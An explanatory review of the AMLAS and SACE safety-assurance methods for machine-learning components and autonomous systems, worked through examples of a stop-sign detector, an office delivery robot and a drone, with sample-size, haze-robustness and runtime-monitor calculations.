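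The requirement therefore has to hold for each sign. Engineers could require detection in 95% of the frames of any given sign, and separately limit the share of signs for which the detector falls short. The original wording, "any stop sign", can be read this way, and Paterson and colleagues start from the chance of missing a single sign. They lose this per-sign information when they convert the requirement to mAP.

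Gauerhof and colleagues had avoided this problem in 2020 by requiring the detector to find each object in at least 80% of frames. That threshold is lower than 95%, but it would rule out detector B because it applies to every object individually. They could not show whether their own model met the requirement because they lacked the software pipeline to produce the evidence.

Simulation might not catch the problem either. If engineers simulate a detector that misses 5% of frames at random, it will practically never miss a sign in all 180 frames, so the car will look safe. To reveal the problem, they would have to simulate errors that cluster on particular signs.

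Hawkins and colleagues warned in 2021 against relying too much on one measure, and Paterson and colleagues repeat that engineers will usually need several. The worked example does not follow that advice, though this does not mean that the method is unsound. An engineer who filled in the stage 2 pattern with these requirements would still have a tidy argument with a serious gap, and it would be up to the reviewers to notice. Paterson and colleagues list the definition of precise metrics for ML safety requirements as an open question.

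### Stage 3: requirements on the data

Since data largely replace the written specification in machine learning, AMLAS requires separate requirements for the data. These cover relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance, the four properties from the 2019 survey. Engineers write the data requirements, explain in a report why these are sufficient, then generate the data and check them. The next table lists the requirements for the stop-sign detector and the kind of answer Paterson and colleagues imagine a team giving.

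| Property | Requirement | Result of the check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance | Images represent those from the car's own camera | The camera was different, but had comparable performance and the same resolution |
| Relevance | All signs are ones found on UK roads | The images came from Germany, so the team has to remove irrelevant signs |
| Accuracy | Each box contains the whole stop sign, even if part is hidden | The team trained its labellers and checked a random sample |
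| Balance | There are equal numbers of each sign in the Highway Code | The team merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and used fewer of the speed-limit signs |
| Completeness | There are samples for each viable combination of conditions | Heavy rain was too rare, so the team added synthetic images |

Removing German signs is one of the weaker answers. It satisfies the requirement as written, but German traffic drives on the right, so the remaining signs will often be on the opposite side of the picture from where a British car would see them. A reviewer could reasonably ask for evidence that this makes no difference.

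The accuracy requirement sets a minimum size for each box but no maximum. Gauerhof and colleagues had noticed that labellers could satisfy such a rule by drawing enormous boxes, so they also required that no box be more than 10% larger than necessary in any dimension. Without a similar limit, the stop-sign team could be measuring IoU against oversized boxes.

Labelling errors can affect results considerably. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of retinal images in which a model's errors fell by 30%, in relative terms, after three specialists resolved their disagreements about labels through discussion instead of by majority vote.

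Data that are balanced between classes can still be unbalanced in other ways. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure, whose training data were 93.6% male. They argue that the developers should have had an explicit requirement for gender balance, because a hospital would use the model for both sexes.

### How complete can the data be?

The six conditions for the stop-sign detector have 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, a total that Paterson and colleagues do not give. They require samples only for "each viable combination", which reduces the number, but someone has to decide which combinations are viable and justify the decision.

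The only shortfall they mention, too little heavy rain, concerns a single level of one condition. The table of conditions has 21 levels, and a data set could include every one while leaving out most of the 1,728 combinations. For example, it might have plenty of heavy rain and damaged signs, but no damaged signs in heavy rain. Checking one condition at a time would therefore not support the requirement as they wrote it.

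One image of each combination would also be very little evidence of whether the detector works there. By the sampling formula for tests without a mistake, a team would need to test the detector on 59 independent signs in one combination, with none missed, to be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one sign in twenty. Testing all 1,728 combinations this way would take about 102,000 encounters with signs. Extra frames of the same sign would not help much, because they are so similar.

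Even then, the data would be complete only for the chosen conditions. These leave out snow, which falls on British roads. Adding snow with four levels would raise the number of combinations to 6,912. The levels are also coarse, with none between a sign that is 10% hidden and one that is half hidden. Hawkins and colleagues accept that engineers may need to divide a continuous quantity into levels, but want an argument for the levels chosen.

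AMLAS gives a road-sign example with 43 kinds of sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. It concludes that complete data is not possible for most practical systems. A team can still look for gaps systematically, such as having no examples of 40 mph signs half hidden in light rain early in the morning, and explain why each gap is acceptable. This is a more modest and more believable claim than completeness. Its strength depends on the explanations, and with hundreds of gaps a team will be tempted to write the same explanation for all of them.

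Synthetic images can fill some gaps in the data, but Hawkins and colleagues expect the team to identify how the simulation differs from reality and show that the differences do not matter for safety.

### A public data set that fell short

Gauerhof and colleagues tried out their data requirements on JAAD, a public collection of driving videos from North America and Eastern Europe. Its cameras had a suitable resolution and position. It failed most of the other requirements:

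- It had no British pelican crossings, which have their own traffic lights.
- It lacked people with disabilities, and people with umbrellas or waterproof jackets. Gauerhof and colleagues also found a lack of variety in skin colour and ethnicity.
- It had no fog, although the car was supposed to work in fog, and no running pedestrians.
- Most of the pedestrians were very close to the car, while the requirement was to identify them from 50 metres.
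- There was little information about how anyone had checked the labels.

The detector they trained on these videos was poor at finding small figures. Its miss rate, averaged over a range of false-detection rates as is standard, was 29% for all pedestrians taller than 50 pixels, but 47% for those between 50 and 75 pixels. Distant pedestrians look small, and they are the ones the car most needs to detect in order to stop in time. The experiment shows that written requirements can reveal a data set's weaknesses before anyone trains a model on it. It does not prove that the shortage of distant pedestrians caused the misses, since small objects are difficult for detectors anyway.

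### Three data sets

AMLAS divides the data into three sets. Developers use the development data to train and tune models, and the internal test data to assess the candidate models. The verification data are for checking the finished model. The people who collect these data must work independently of the developers and not share the details with them.

Secrecy matters because a model can easily learn individual examples. If developers discover that the detector fails on one foggy picture, they can add it to the training data and train until the detector gets it right. The detector may still fail on other foggy pictures, and the test would no longer reveal this.

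Collecting verification data also takes a different attitude. Hawkins and colleagues want the collectors to look for realistic ways to make the model fail, including combinations of conditions too rare to appear in ordinary driving data. Their example is a car using its high beam that meets another vehicle on the wrong side of an icy road in fog and rain.

The two versions of AMLAS do not quite agree on whether verification data must meet all the data requirements. In 2021 Hawkins and colleagues said that all three data sets must. In the later version, Paterson and colleagues say that verification data need not be balanced or complete, because they should over-represent difficult cases. The later view makes more sense, but their argument pattern still applies the same four properties to all three sets. A team would do better to write separate requirements for the verification data, and should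 not treat a failure rate measured on deliberately difficult cases as an estimate of the failure rate on the road.

To complete stage 3, the team argues that its data requirements are sufficient to make a safe enough model possible, and that its data satisfy them. Validation results can support the claim that the data satisfy the requirements. The claim that the requirements are sufficient depends much more on expert judgement, and Paterson and colleagues still consider the safety justification for the four properties an open question for the method.

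## AMLAS, 2021: training, verifying and deploying the model

Once the requirements and data are in place, developers can train a model. Stages 4 to 6 of AMLAS cover training, checking the finished model against its ML safety requirements, and installing it in the system that will use it.

### Stage 4: training and the development log

Developers first choose a type of model. For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues choose YOLO, a widely used neural network for finding objects in images, because it has already worked in other driving applications. A neural network isn't always the best choice. Hawkins and colleagues note that decision trees do very well on some medical prognosis problems, and that clinicians can understand how a tree reaches its decisions when there are few inputs.

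Developers then train many candidate models with different settings. They have to guard against overfitting. An overfitted model has learned peculiarities of the development data, such as noise from one sensor, and does badly on new data. To limit this, developers can stop training once the loss levels off, or add a penalty to the loss for every neuron so that training favours simpler models.

AMLAS requires developers to record these choices, with their reasons, in a model development log. For example, an entry might give the detector's confidence threshold and explain that the developers chose it to keep false detections below a certain number. When a model fails a test, the failure seldom shows what to change, but the team can check the log to see what it has already tried.

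To save effort, Paterson and colleagues suggest starting from a network trained for a self-driving truck and continuing its training on the new data, because the driving scenes are similar. The detector would then also depend on the truck's training images, which the team may never have checked against its own data requirements. If any of those images were also in the verification data, the final test would be easier than it looked. A good log entry for this choice would address both problems.

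In the stage 4 argument pattern, this log is the evidence for three separate claims: that the type of model, its parameters and the development process are all appropriate. The developers write the log themselves, so a reviewer is largely judging whether their explanations are convincing.

### Choosing between candidates

Developers test each candidate model on the internal test data. If none meets the ML safety requirements, they return to an earlier stage. For example, they might collect more sunny images if a model fails more often in bright sunlight.

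Often several candidate models pass, with some missing fewer signs and others making fewer false detections. In this table, which uses invented figures, all four candidates meet the limits of 5% for missed signs and 1% for false detections.

| Candidate | Frames with a sign in which it misses the sign | Frames without a sign in which it reports one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 3% | 0.4% |
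| 3 | 4.5% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 4% | 0.5% |

The team can discard candidate 4, because candidate 2 is better on both measures. The other three are Pareto optimal, so switching from one to another improves one measure only by worsening the other. Paterson and colleagues would choose among such models based on what the car does after a missed sign or a false detection in a single frame. The choice may differ between rural and urban roads.

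Human performance can help with the choice. Hawkins and colleagues describe a model that sorts eye patients into four groups, from urgent referral to observation. Its developers compared it with eight specialists on the same cases. The model labelled urgent cases as routine 13 times, while one specialist did so 20 times. Such a comparison gives the team a benchmark, although specialists vary and it doesn't settle how many errors are acceptable.

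Picking the best of many candidates also makes the winner look better than it is. Suppose 20 candidates all miss signs in 5.5% of frames, just over the 5% limit, and the team tests them on 1,000 independent frames. Each has roughly a one in four chance of passing by luck. If their errors were unrelated, at least one would almost certainly pass. Candidates tested on the same images tend to make some of the same errors, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it.

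### Stage 5: independent and difficult tests

This is one reason why AMLAS requires a second test on verification data that the developers have never seen. A team that selected a model that did well by luck will probably find out from this test, provided that nobody used the verification data to make the selection.

Hawkins and colleagues want verification to be more independent of development when the model is more critical. For a medical model, the verification data might come from different hospitals than the development data. For the most critical models, a separate team or even organisation might do the testing. The testers keep a verification log, which explains why they ran each test and how they withheld the verification data from the developers. Every ML safety requirement needs at least one verification activity.

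The verification data should be difficult as well as independent, because easy data would mostly confirm what the internal tests had already shown. Paterson and colleagues add stop-sign images at the extremes of each condition, and combinations that are hard for human drivers or that earlier autonomous systems handled badly, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. When they can't find real images of these situations, they alter existing ones.

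Test results can also be inconclusive. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a network that predicts a vehicle's stopping distance and is safe at every tested combination of temperature, humidity and rain except three. The testers then need more data around those three points to find out where the unsafe regions begin and end.

### The fog test

Fog is a particular problem for the invented car's sensors. Paterson and colleagues want the detector to be at least as good at spotting stop signs in fog as a highly competent human driver. They propose using DeepCert, a tool for measuring how much haze, blur or change of contrast an image classifier can withstand. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, simulate haze by mixing the colour x of each pixel with a haze colour C:

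x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC

The perturbation level ε stands for the density of the haze. At ε = 0 the image is unchanged, and at ε = 1 it is a blank rectangle of colour C. At ε = 0.5, the colour difference between any two points is half what it was in the original image.

For each image, DeepCert searches for the haze level at which the classifier misclassifies it. It tries 0.5 first, then 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the result, and keeps halving the interval until it is narrower than 0.002, which takes nine steps. Repeating this for many images gives a graph of accuracy against haze.

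Paterson, Wu and colleagues tried the method on six classifiers of German speed-limit signs. The most accurate one on clear images was right 98.8% of the time, but another, at 98.4%, did better once the haze level ε passed about 0.7. They suggest that a car able to sense haze could switch between models. Both classifiers gave the same speed limit for a completely blank image, so signs with that limit seemed almost unaffected by haze, even though the classifiers could no longer distinguish them in heavy haze.

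For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues show an example graph in which mean average precision (mAP) falls as the fog level, ε, increases, and drops below the required 0.90 when ε exceeds 0.5. The graph does not come from tests of a real detector. If such tests gave similar results, a team could argue that the detector meets its robustness requirement in fog, as long as 0.5 is more fog than the car would normally encounter.

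That condition is hard to check, because forecasters measure fog by visibility in metres. A standard approximation from optics, which Paterson and colleagues do not use, gives a rough conversion from visibility to ε. In uniform fog, contrast falls exponentially with distance, and visibility is roughly the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. For a sign at distance d and visibility V, this gives ε = 1 − 0.05^(d/V).

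| Visibility | ε for a sign 80 metres away | Distance at which ε is 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 metres | 0.21 | 231 metres |
| 350 metres | 0.50 | 81 metres |
| 200 metres | 0.70 | 46 metres |
| 100 metres | 0.91 | 23 metres |

On these figures, a detector that works up to a haze level of 0.5 could see stop signs at the required 80 metres only when visibility is at least about 350 metres. With visibility of 100 metres, the car would have to be within 23 metres of the sign before the haze between them fell to a level that the detector had passed. The threshold could still be useful evidence, but the team would have to state the visibility and distance to which it applies. The team would also need results from human drivers to show that the detector matches them.

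Paterson, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the haze formula is a simplification. It treats every pixel alike, whereas real fog hides distant objects more than near ones.

### What formal verification can prove

DeepCert's search can miss failures because it tries only a few levels of haze. Paterson, Wu and colleagues found an example in a collection of small everyday pictures. One classifier identified a truck in light haze, classified it as a car when the haze level ε reached 0.07, identified it correctly again at 0.18, and classified it as a bird at 0.365. The search reported 0.365 and missed the first mistake because it never tried a level below 0.25.

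Formal verification found that mistake. It uses mathematics to check every level in a range at once. DeepCert gives a program called Marabou a set of conditions:

- ε lies between 0 and some limit p.
- Every pixel follows the haze formula.
- The network's output is what it would compute from the hazy image.
- Some wrong label scores at least as high as the right one.

If Marabou finds values that satisfy all the conditions, it has found a level of haze that changes the label the classifier gives the image. If it shows that no such values exist, it has proved that no haze up to p, as the formula defines haze, changes that label. The proof doesn't cover other images, even of the same sign.

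In these experiments, formal verification covered 30 images for each of four small networks. On the road signs, its results agreed with the search every time. The two sign classifiers it covered were right only 82% and 85% of the time on clear images, and the two classifiers for everyday pictures were right less than half the time. The much more accurate convolutional networks, a type designed for images, were checked only with the search. A team that wanted proofs might therefore have to accept a less accurate model.

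A formal proof can also establish a property that doesn't represent the safety requirement. Many formal methods prove that a label stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount. Hawkins and colleagues observe that a network's tolerance of pixel changes of up to 0.06 is a poor guide to how well it works in rain. The haze experiments support this observation. For one sign, the classifier that was less tolerant of arbitrary pixel changes withstood more haze, up to 0.62 compared with 0.53. AMLAS therefore requires a written justification that the property proved represents the safety requirement.

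This is easier when the inputs have a physical meaning. Hawkins and colleagues cite ACAS Xu, which advises uncrewed aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. Its networks take just five inputs, so researchers could check whole regions of possible encounters for inconsistent advice.

Image networks are much larger. An annual contest for verification tools gives an idea of the sizes that researchers now attempt. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe problems that include these:

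| Network | Parameters | Inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu | About 13,000 | 5 |
| Three classifiers of German road signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to about 12,000 |
| VGG-16, a classifier of everyday images | 138 million | About 150,000 |

These are the sizes that tools attempted, and a tool scores nothing for a problem if it runs out of time. The problems can also be narrow. The road-sign set uses three images per network, and some of the VGG-16 problems change a single pixel. The contest also includes a simplified YOLO detector.

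Detectors are harder to verify than classifiers because they also have to put boxes in the right places. *VerifIoU* (2024) presents a way to prove that the box around an airport runway stays stable when the image changes slightly, but it handles only a single box and leaves YOLO models for future work. According to *ROSAR* (2024), a paper on finding objects in sonar images, formally verifying full-sized detectors like YOLOX, a relative of YOLO, is infeasible in most cases with limited resources. Paterson and colleagues also say that current methods cannot handle the networks used in many industrial applications. Most of the evidence for the stop-sign detector would therefore have to come from testing.

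### How many frames are enough?

The component is allowed to report a non-existent stop sign in fewer than 1% of frames. AMLAS doesn't prescribe a sample size for showing this. Under the sampling formula for error-free tests, a team needs 299 independent frames with no false detections to claim a rate below 1% with 95% confidence, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05.

A detector has to be much better than the requirement to pass reliably. One with a true rate of 0.5% would pass only 22% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1% would pass 74% of the time. The team could plan a larger test, with 473 frames if it allowed one false detection or 628 if it allowed two.

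At 30 frames a second, 299 frames is only ten seconds of video. Such a video would not be adequate evidence, because consecutive frames are not independent. The car barely moves between them, so the detector receives almost the same picture and will probably give the same result. Ten seconds without a false detection on an empty road is very little evidence of how the detector would perform on a street full of red advertising boards.

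If a test consists of clips of m frames each, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same clip, then n frames contain roughly as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ten clips of 30 frames and a correlation of 0.9, the 300 frames are equivalent to about 11 independent ones, and 11 tests without a mistake only show that the error rate is below about 24%. The team would do better to take one frame from each of 299 unrelated places.

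Those places should also be a random sample of the roads where the car will drive, so the team needs this test as well as the one on deliberately difficult images.

Testing for much rarer failures takes far more data, and the failures that matter most for safety may be very rare. One example is a false detection that lasts long enough to make the car brake on a motorway. If the limit were one such event in 100,000 miles, the team would need about 300,000 miles without one. That is 10,000 hours of driving at 30 mph, and the team might have to start again after a significant change to the model.

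### Stage 6: putting the model into the car

A model that passes its tests on a developer's computer may behave differently in a car. In the 2025 version of AMLAS, engineers list their assumptions about the hardware, sensors, software libraries and likely inputs, then check the real platform against the list.

The stop-sign detector fails one of these checks. Its developers trained it with the software library TensorFlow, but the car's computer needs a lighter version, TensorFlow Lite, which stores the model's weights less precisely. The installed model therefore differs slightly from the one that passed stage 5. Because a model that only just passed might fail after this change, Paterson and colleagues rerun the verification tests on the car's own hardware to show that the installed model still meets its safety requirements.

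In integration testing, engineers then check the component as part of the whole system by running realistic scenarios, such as changing lanes on a motorway or crossing a roundabout. They also check timing, because a correct detection is no use if it arrives too late. Hawkins and colleagues accept simulation if the team can show that it represents the real environment, but warn that simulators often reproduce sensor noise poorly. They prefer tests with real hardware where practical. A team can also run a new system in the background while a proven one remains in control, or use experienced drivers on a test track.

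AMLAS also requires monitoring after deployment, because conditions on the road keep changing. Hawkins and colleagues describe a pedestrian detector intended only for daylight. The car measures the light and hands control back to a human driver when it gets too dark. Statistical checks can also show whether camera images still resemble the training data. In the fog example, the car would need to estimate visibility to recognize when conditions were outside those its detector had passed in testing.

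The system must monitor the model's outputs as well. Engineers predict the errors the model is likely to make, record them in an erroneous behaviour log and design the car to cope with them. For example, if a pedestrian disappears for a few frames behind a parked van, the car can assume that the person is still there.

Another method is to combine several frames. Hawkins and colleagues describe a detector that needs to be right 80% of the time but cannot achieve this in every frame. The car therefore uses the majority result from a series of frames. If a detector were right in 80% of frames and its errors were independent, a majority of five frames would be right 94% of the time. Voting would not correct an error that persisted through every frame.

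Paterson and colleagues use the term "online monitoring" for these checks during use. They add offline monitoring, which looks for slower changes, such as a new design of road sign, that could make the safety requirements themselves out of date.

### The finished safety case

The completed patterns combine into an argument that the detector meets its safety requirements in the defined environment. Each part of the argument has evidence but also depends on someone's judgement.

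| Claim | Main evidence | What people still have to judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The ML safety requirements are a valid translation of the component's requirements | Expert review or simulation | Whether an mAP of 0.90 makes the car safe enough |
| The data are sufficient | Data validation results | Whether the team chose the right conditions and can justify the gaps |
| The development approach is appropriate | Development log | Whether the developers' reasons are good ones |
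| The model meets each ML safety requirement | Verification results | Whether the tests were hard enough and the sample large enough |
| A formal property represents the requirement | Written justification | Whether a proof about simulated haze applies to real fog |
| The system copes with the model's errors | Erroneous behaviour log and integration tests | Whether the team has predicted the dangerous errors |
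| The component stays safe in use | Monitoring plans and results | Whether the monitors would notice the changes that matter |

Much of the evidence consists of measurements that another team could repeat. The judgements in the right-hand column are harder to check, so AMLAS calls for written justifications that a reviewer can challenge. It doesn't specify how strong a justification has to be.

The 2021 guidance also leaves developers to support some claims themselves. Hawkins and colleagues do not develop the arguments that the test platform is close enough to the real one, or that the mathematical model used in a proof matches the trained network. They say a complete safety case needs evidence that the component continues to meet its requirements in operation. Developers cannot have all of this evidence before the cars are on the road.

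## SACE, 2022: the safety argument for the whole autonomous system

A car with an excellent stop-sign detector can still be dangerous, because its decision software may respond badly to a correct detection or the road may contain something nobody allowed for. AMLAS leaves such problems to the safety case for the whole system. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Osborne and colleagues, 2022) explains how to build that safety case. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) revised the guidance under the same title, mainly changing its last stage.

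### Why safe components are not enough

*The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes an autonomous system as repeating four steps: sense, understand, decide and act. A detector does part of the understanding. Even when the system understands its situation perfectly, it can still make a dangerous decision. For example, a medical device may classify a patient's vital signs correctly but leave the dose unchanged when the patient needs more.

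Hazards also depend on the operating context. McDermid and colleagues point out that the same humanoid robot would need different precautions in a retirement home than in a factory. London's Docklands Light Railway has run without drivers for decades with a good safety record, helped by barriers that keep people off its tracks and signals that control its traffic. A self-driving car has no such protection. In the University of York's announcement of SACE, Richard Hawkins said that assurance must cover the system, its environment and the interactions between everyone and everything in it.

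SACE has eight stages and 31 activities. Engineers begin with a concept for the system and work down to requirements for its subsystems. AMLAS then covers any learned components. SACE supplements a company's existing safety process. It doesn't cover work done after deployment or the extra risks of several autonomous systems working together.

### The top of the argument

The main claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. Hawkins and colleagues divide this claim according to whether the system is inside or outside its defined operating context.

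| Claim | What it rests on |
| --- | --- |
| The system is sufficiently safe inside its defined operating context | Mitigation of all the hazardous scenarios |
| All hazardous scenarios are sufficiently mitigated | A system that satisfies its safe operating concept, a set of rules for safe behaviour |
| The system satisfies its safe operating concept | Arguments about requirements and failures, repeated at each level of the design |
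| The system remains sufficiently safe outside its defined operating context | Recognising the boundary, crossing it safely and having a strategy for the other side |

An argument of this form can look sound even when the list of scenarios is incomplete. If a team identifies three hazardous scenarios and deals with all three, every branch of the diagram ends in evidence, even if the team missed 30 others. Hawkins and colleagues therefore attach confidence arguments at "assurance claim points", which they draw as black squares. One is on the link between the claim that all hazardous scenarios are mitigated and the list of those scenarios. It leads to a separate argument that gives reasons to believe the list is good enough.

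Other confidence arguments concern the operating context, the safe operating concept, and the requirements, design and test evidence at each level. Another concerns the definition of "sufficiently safe", which SACE takes as given. Hawkins and colleagues use self-driving cars to show how hard this is to define. The Law Commission asked the public whether such a car should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who doesn't cause accidents, or safer than the average driver. None of the three options won a majority.

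### Stage 1: defining the operating context

Engineers first define what the system will do by itself. One example in the guidance is a robot that delivers small packages around an office. It can't load or unload them, so the safety case relies on a person to do this safely.

Next, the engineers write an operational domain model, which describes the conditions in which the system should work. Deciding how much detail to include is difficult. The office robot's model might list walls and doors, but some sensors, such as lidar (which measures distance with laser light), can't detect translucent ones. Hawkins and colleagues therefore want the model to include their material. For a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, they want children and adults listed separately. But if the model includes too much detail, there are soon too many combinations to analyse.

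The engineers then describe operating scenarios, which are sequences of events within the domain. In one scenario, the robot and a member of staff approach a right-angled corner from opposite directions. People with different kinds of experience review the scenarios, perhaps using simulations. The team can also compare the scenarios with records of similar systems in use.

### Stage 2: finding hazardous scenarios

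To find the hazards, engineers break each scenario into steps and look for points where the system makes a decision. They compare the real state of the world with the system's "belief state", the state recorded in its software, and then work through the possible decisions. This table gives the main results for an object in the office robot's path.

| Object really there? | Object recorded by the robot? | Decision | Outcome |
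| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | Continue at the same speed | Collision |
| Yes | Yes | Continue more slowly | Less severe collision |
| Yes | Yes | Change path | Safe |
| Yes | Yes | Stop and wait | Possible obstruction |
| Yes | No | Continue at the same speed | Collision |
| Yes | No | Continue more slowly | Less severe collision |
| No | No | Continue at the same speed | Safe |

A full table would have 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 rows, including those in which the robot records an object that isn't there. A car that makes this kind of error at a roundabout, and stops for a non-existent cyclist, may be hit from behind.

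The team writes each hazardous scenario in a standard form with three parts: what the system is doing, the relevant state of the environment, and the decision. In one, the robot is travelling along its planned route, a stationary object is in the way, and the robot neither slows down nor turns. Hawkins and colleagues leave out the robot's belief state because they treat it as a possible cause, so the same scenario covers a robot that failed to detect the object and one that detected it and carried on. In assessing severity, the team estimates that the collision might bruise an adult but break a small child's bones, and that a wet floor could make it worse by reducing the braking.

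The method works well for one object at a time, but the tables grow quickly. Five yes-or-no features of the environment give 32 real states, 32 belief states and four decisions, or 4,096 rows, so engineers have to choose which features to analyse together. "Change path" is safe in the table only because the table includes no other object that the robot could hit.

The confidence argument for the list of hazardous scenarios has three supporting claims:

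- The team correctly analysed the decisions in all the operating scenarios.
- It adequately considered interactions with the environment.
- Validation gives confidence in the resulting list.

The evidence for the first two claims is the team's analysis report. The evidence for the third is a validation report, which might describe an independent expert's review or further simulation. Both reports are mostly evidence that people worked carefully. Careful work makes omissions less likely, but a reviewer who shares the team's assumptions could miss the same scenario.

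### Stages 3 and 4: from a safe operating concept to requirements

The safe operating concept combines the definition of "sufficiently safe" with safety requirements for the whole system. These requirements must concern behaviour observable from outside the system. For example, a car must stay far enough behind the vehicle in front to react if that vehicle brakes suddenly. Requirements on the car's brakes come later, once there is a design.

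The concept may also include reduced operating domains, which are tighter limits for particular conditions. For example, a passenger shuttle that loses its long-range sensors can continue to a safe place at low speed using its short-range ones.

In stage 4, engineers turn these requirements into more detailed ones at each level of the design. They might first divide a self-driving car into sensing, control and actuation, then divide perception, which is part of control, into tasks such as detection and prediction. At each level, they have to explain why meeting the new requirements would satisfy the intent of those at the level above. If they buy a sensor that can't meet its requirement, they may have to change the design and work through the requirements again.

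The guidance doesn't take the office robot as far as a numerical requirement, but simple mechanics can complete the example with invented figures. Suppose the system requirement is that the robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from any object in its path. It travels at speed v = 1 metre per second, takes t = 0.5 seconds to react, and brakes at a = 1 metre per second squared on a dry floor. Its stopping distance is:

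d = vt + v²/(2a) = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 metre

The robot must therefore detect objects at least 1.5 metres away. If a wet floor halves its braking, the stopping distance rises to 1.5 metres and the detection distance to 2 metres. If the team left wet floors out of the operational domain model, it would probably require a detection distance of only 1.5 metres. On a wet floor, the robot would then slide until it touched the object, even if the detector met that requirement perfectly.

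The corner is harder because a better detector wouldn't help. If a person standing around the corner comes into view only 1 metre away, the robot must stop within 0.5 metres to leave a gap of 0.5 metres on a wet floor. It therefore can't approach faster than 0.5 metres per second, and it must go slower still if the person is walking towards it. The requirement now applies to the software that plans the robot's speed. Hawkins and colleagues also give a sample requirement for a moving robot to sound a warning when a person is present. At a blind corner, the robot would have to sound it before detecting anyone.

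McDermid and colleagues describe two further York methods that help with this translation. One analyses how errors in sensing and understanding could lead to hazards. The other looks for decisions that would be undesirable even if the system understood its surroundings perfectly.

### Stage 5: design and runtime assurance

At each level, designers have to consider robustness (here, coping with unexpected conditions) and fault tolerance (coping with faults in the system itself). They often use redundancy for both, but the redundant parts need to differ, because two identical cameras will probably fail in the same glare. Separate teams might develop them, or work from different specifications. Hawkins and colleagues warn that diversity is particularly hard to achieve in software.

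A runtime monitor checks the system's behaviour against set limits while it operates. Habli and colleagues describe an arrangement from aviation called runtime assurance, in which the monitor switches from a learned function to a traditional, usually less adaptable one if performance falls below a threshold. For example, a learned component might help stabilise a drone, while a monitor blocks any command for a sudden, large change of direction before it reaches the propellers. The learned component then contributes less to the risk of a collision, and Habli and colleagues say its assurance requirements may become less onerous.

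A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. Let p be the rate at which the learned function does something dangerous, m the share of those failures that the monitor misses, and b the chance that the backup fails to prevent harm after a switch. The rate of harm is then:

p × [m + (1 − m)b]

If p is one in 1,000 hours and m and b are both 1%, the result is about one in 50,000 hours. By the sampling formula, showing that rate directly would take about 150,000 hours of testing without a failure, while showing that p is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000.

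The team also needs evidence about the monitor and the backup. To claim with 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than 1% of dangerous failures, the team would have to test it on 299 failures like those that occur in use, and it would have to catch them all. Hawkins and colleagues say the monitor should be independent of the components it checks, but allow it to use the same inputs. If fog on a shared camera made the monitor miss half the failures, the rate of harm would rise to about one in 2,000 hours. The calculation also leaves out unnecessary switches to the backup, each of which exposes people to the backup's risks.

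Monitoring works best when engineers can define a dangerous output in advance, as they can for a drone's change of direction. It is much weaker for an image classifier, because the monitor has no correct answer to compare against while the system is running. If the office robot's detector reports an empty corridor, the monitor would have to be a better detector to tell reliably whether the report was wrong. Otherwise, it can check only indirect signs, such as whether another sensor agrees or whether an object has suddenly vanished between frames. A detector that consistently misses a glass door may pass these checks.

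### Stage 6: failures that the design introduces

A system can meet all its requirements and still do something dangerous. In stage 6, engineers use established techniques to look for such behaviour in the chosen design. One is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which they apply a list of guidewords to each part of the design. For a perception component, "less" could mean detecting fewer objects than are present, and "other than" could mean misclassifying an object. Hawkins and colleagues suggest new guidewords for autonomous systems, such as "intermittent" and "erroneous but credible".

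The team can identify some failures only after choosing particular parts. A shuttle might drive too close to the footpath because its cameras work badly in strong, low sunlight. The office robot's detector might miss translucent walls. The guidance proposes adding a second sensor of a different type. The team then has to repeat the analysis, because the new sensor may cause other failures.

### Stage 7: operation outside the defined context

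Systems sometimes leave their domain, the conditions their makers planned for. A car may meet a flash flood, or wind may blow a drone out to sea. Engineers need to show that the system can recognise the domain's boundary, cross it safely and keep the risk low outside it.

Recognising the boundary can be difficult. An agricultural robot that can work in rain but not in snow, for example, may be unable to detect when sleet has turned to snow. Engineers can use a substitute measurement and leave a margin. A car could treat the rain level that triggers its fast wipers as its limit, provided this is below the true limit. A drone that can fly in steady winds below 15 km/h and gusts of up to 20 km/h could use a simpler limit of 12 km/h. Such margins reduce the time the system is available. They also don't stop it from switching rapidly in and out of autonomous operation when conditions hover around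 the limit, so the team may need to set a minimum time before it resumes.

How a system should act outside its domain depends on the system. A submersible that has gone too deep can rise, and a satellite that has lost contact can point its solar panels at the sun and wait for commands. A car in extreme weather can't change the weather, and it has passengers and other road users to protect.

Handing control to a person is often a poor solution. Hawkins and colleagues cite research in which drivers took around 35 seconds to stabilise a car's steering after taking over. At 70 mph, a car travels more than a kilometre in that time. People are also bad at monitoring a machine when they rarely have to intervene, and they lose their skills without practice. McDermid and colleagues suggest that, for this reason, cars with shared control may pose higher risks than more fully autonomous ones.

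### Stage 8: verifying the system

Engineers can verify each level of the design with tests, mathematical proofs or both. Hawkins and colleagues advise using proofs cautiously and combining them with tests, because a proof covers only a model of the system and its surroundings. The tests should cover every safety requirement, a sufficient range of conditions and their combinations, the operating scenarios, and rare events that could do serious harm. As in AMLAS, teams can use simulation to add more cases if they can justify the simulation's realism.

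In the 2022 version, the team records its planned tests and the reasons for them in a verification log. The 2026 version moves these to a separate plan and uses the log to record what the testers did, including any problems. It also adds a claim that the testing was trustworthy. A reviewer can now compare the plan with the log to see whether a difficult test was left out.

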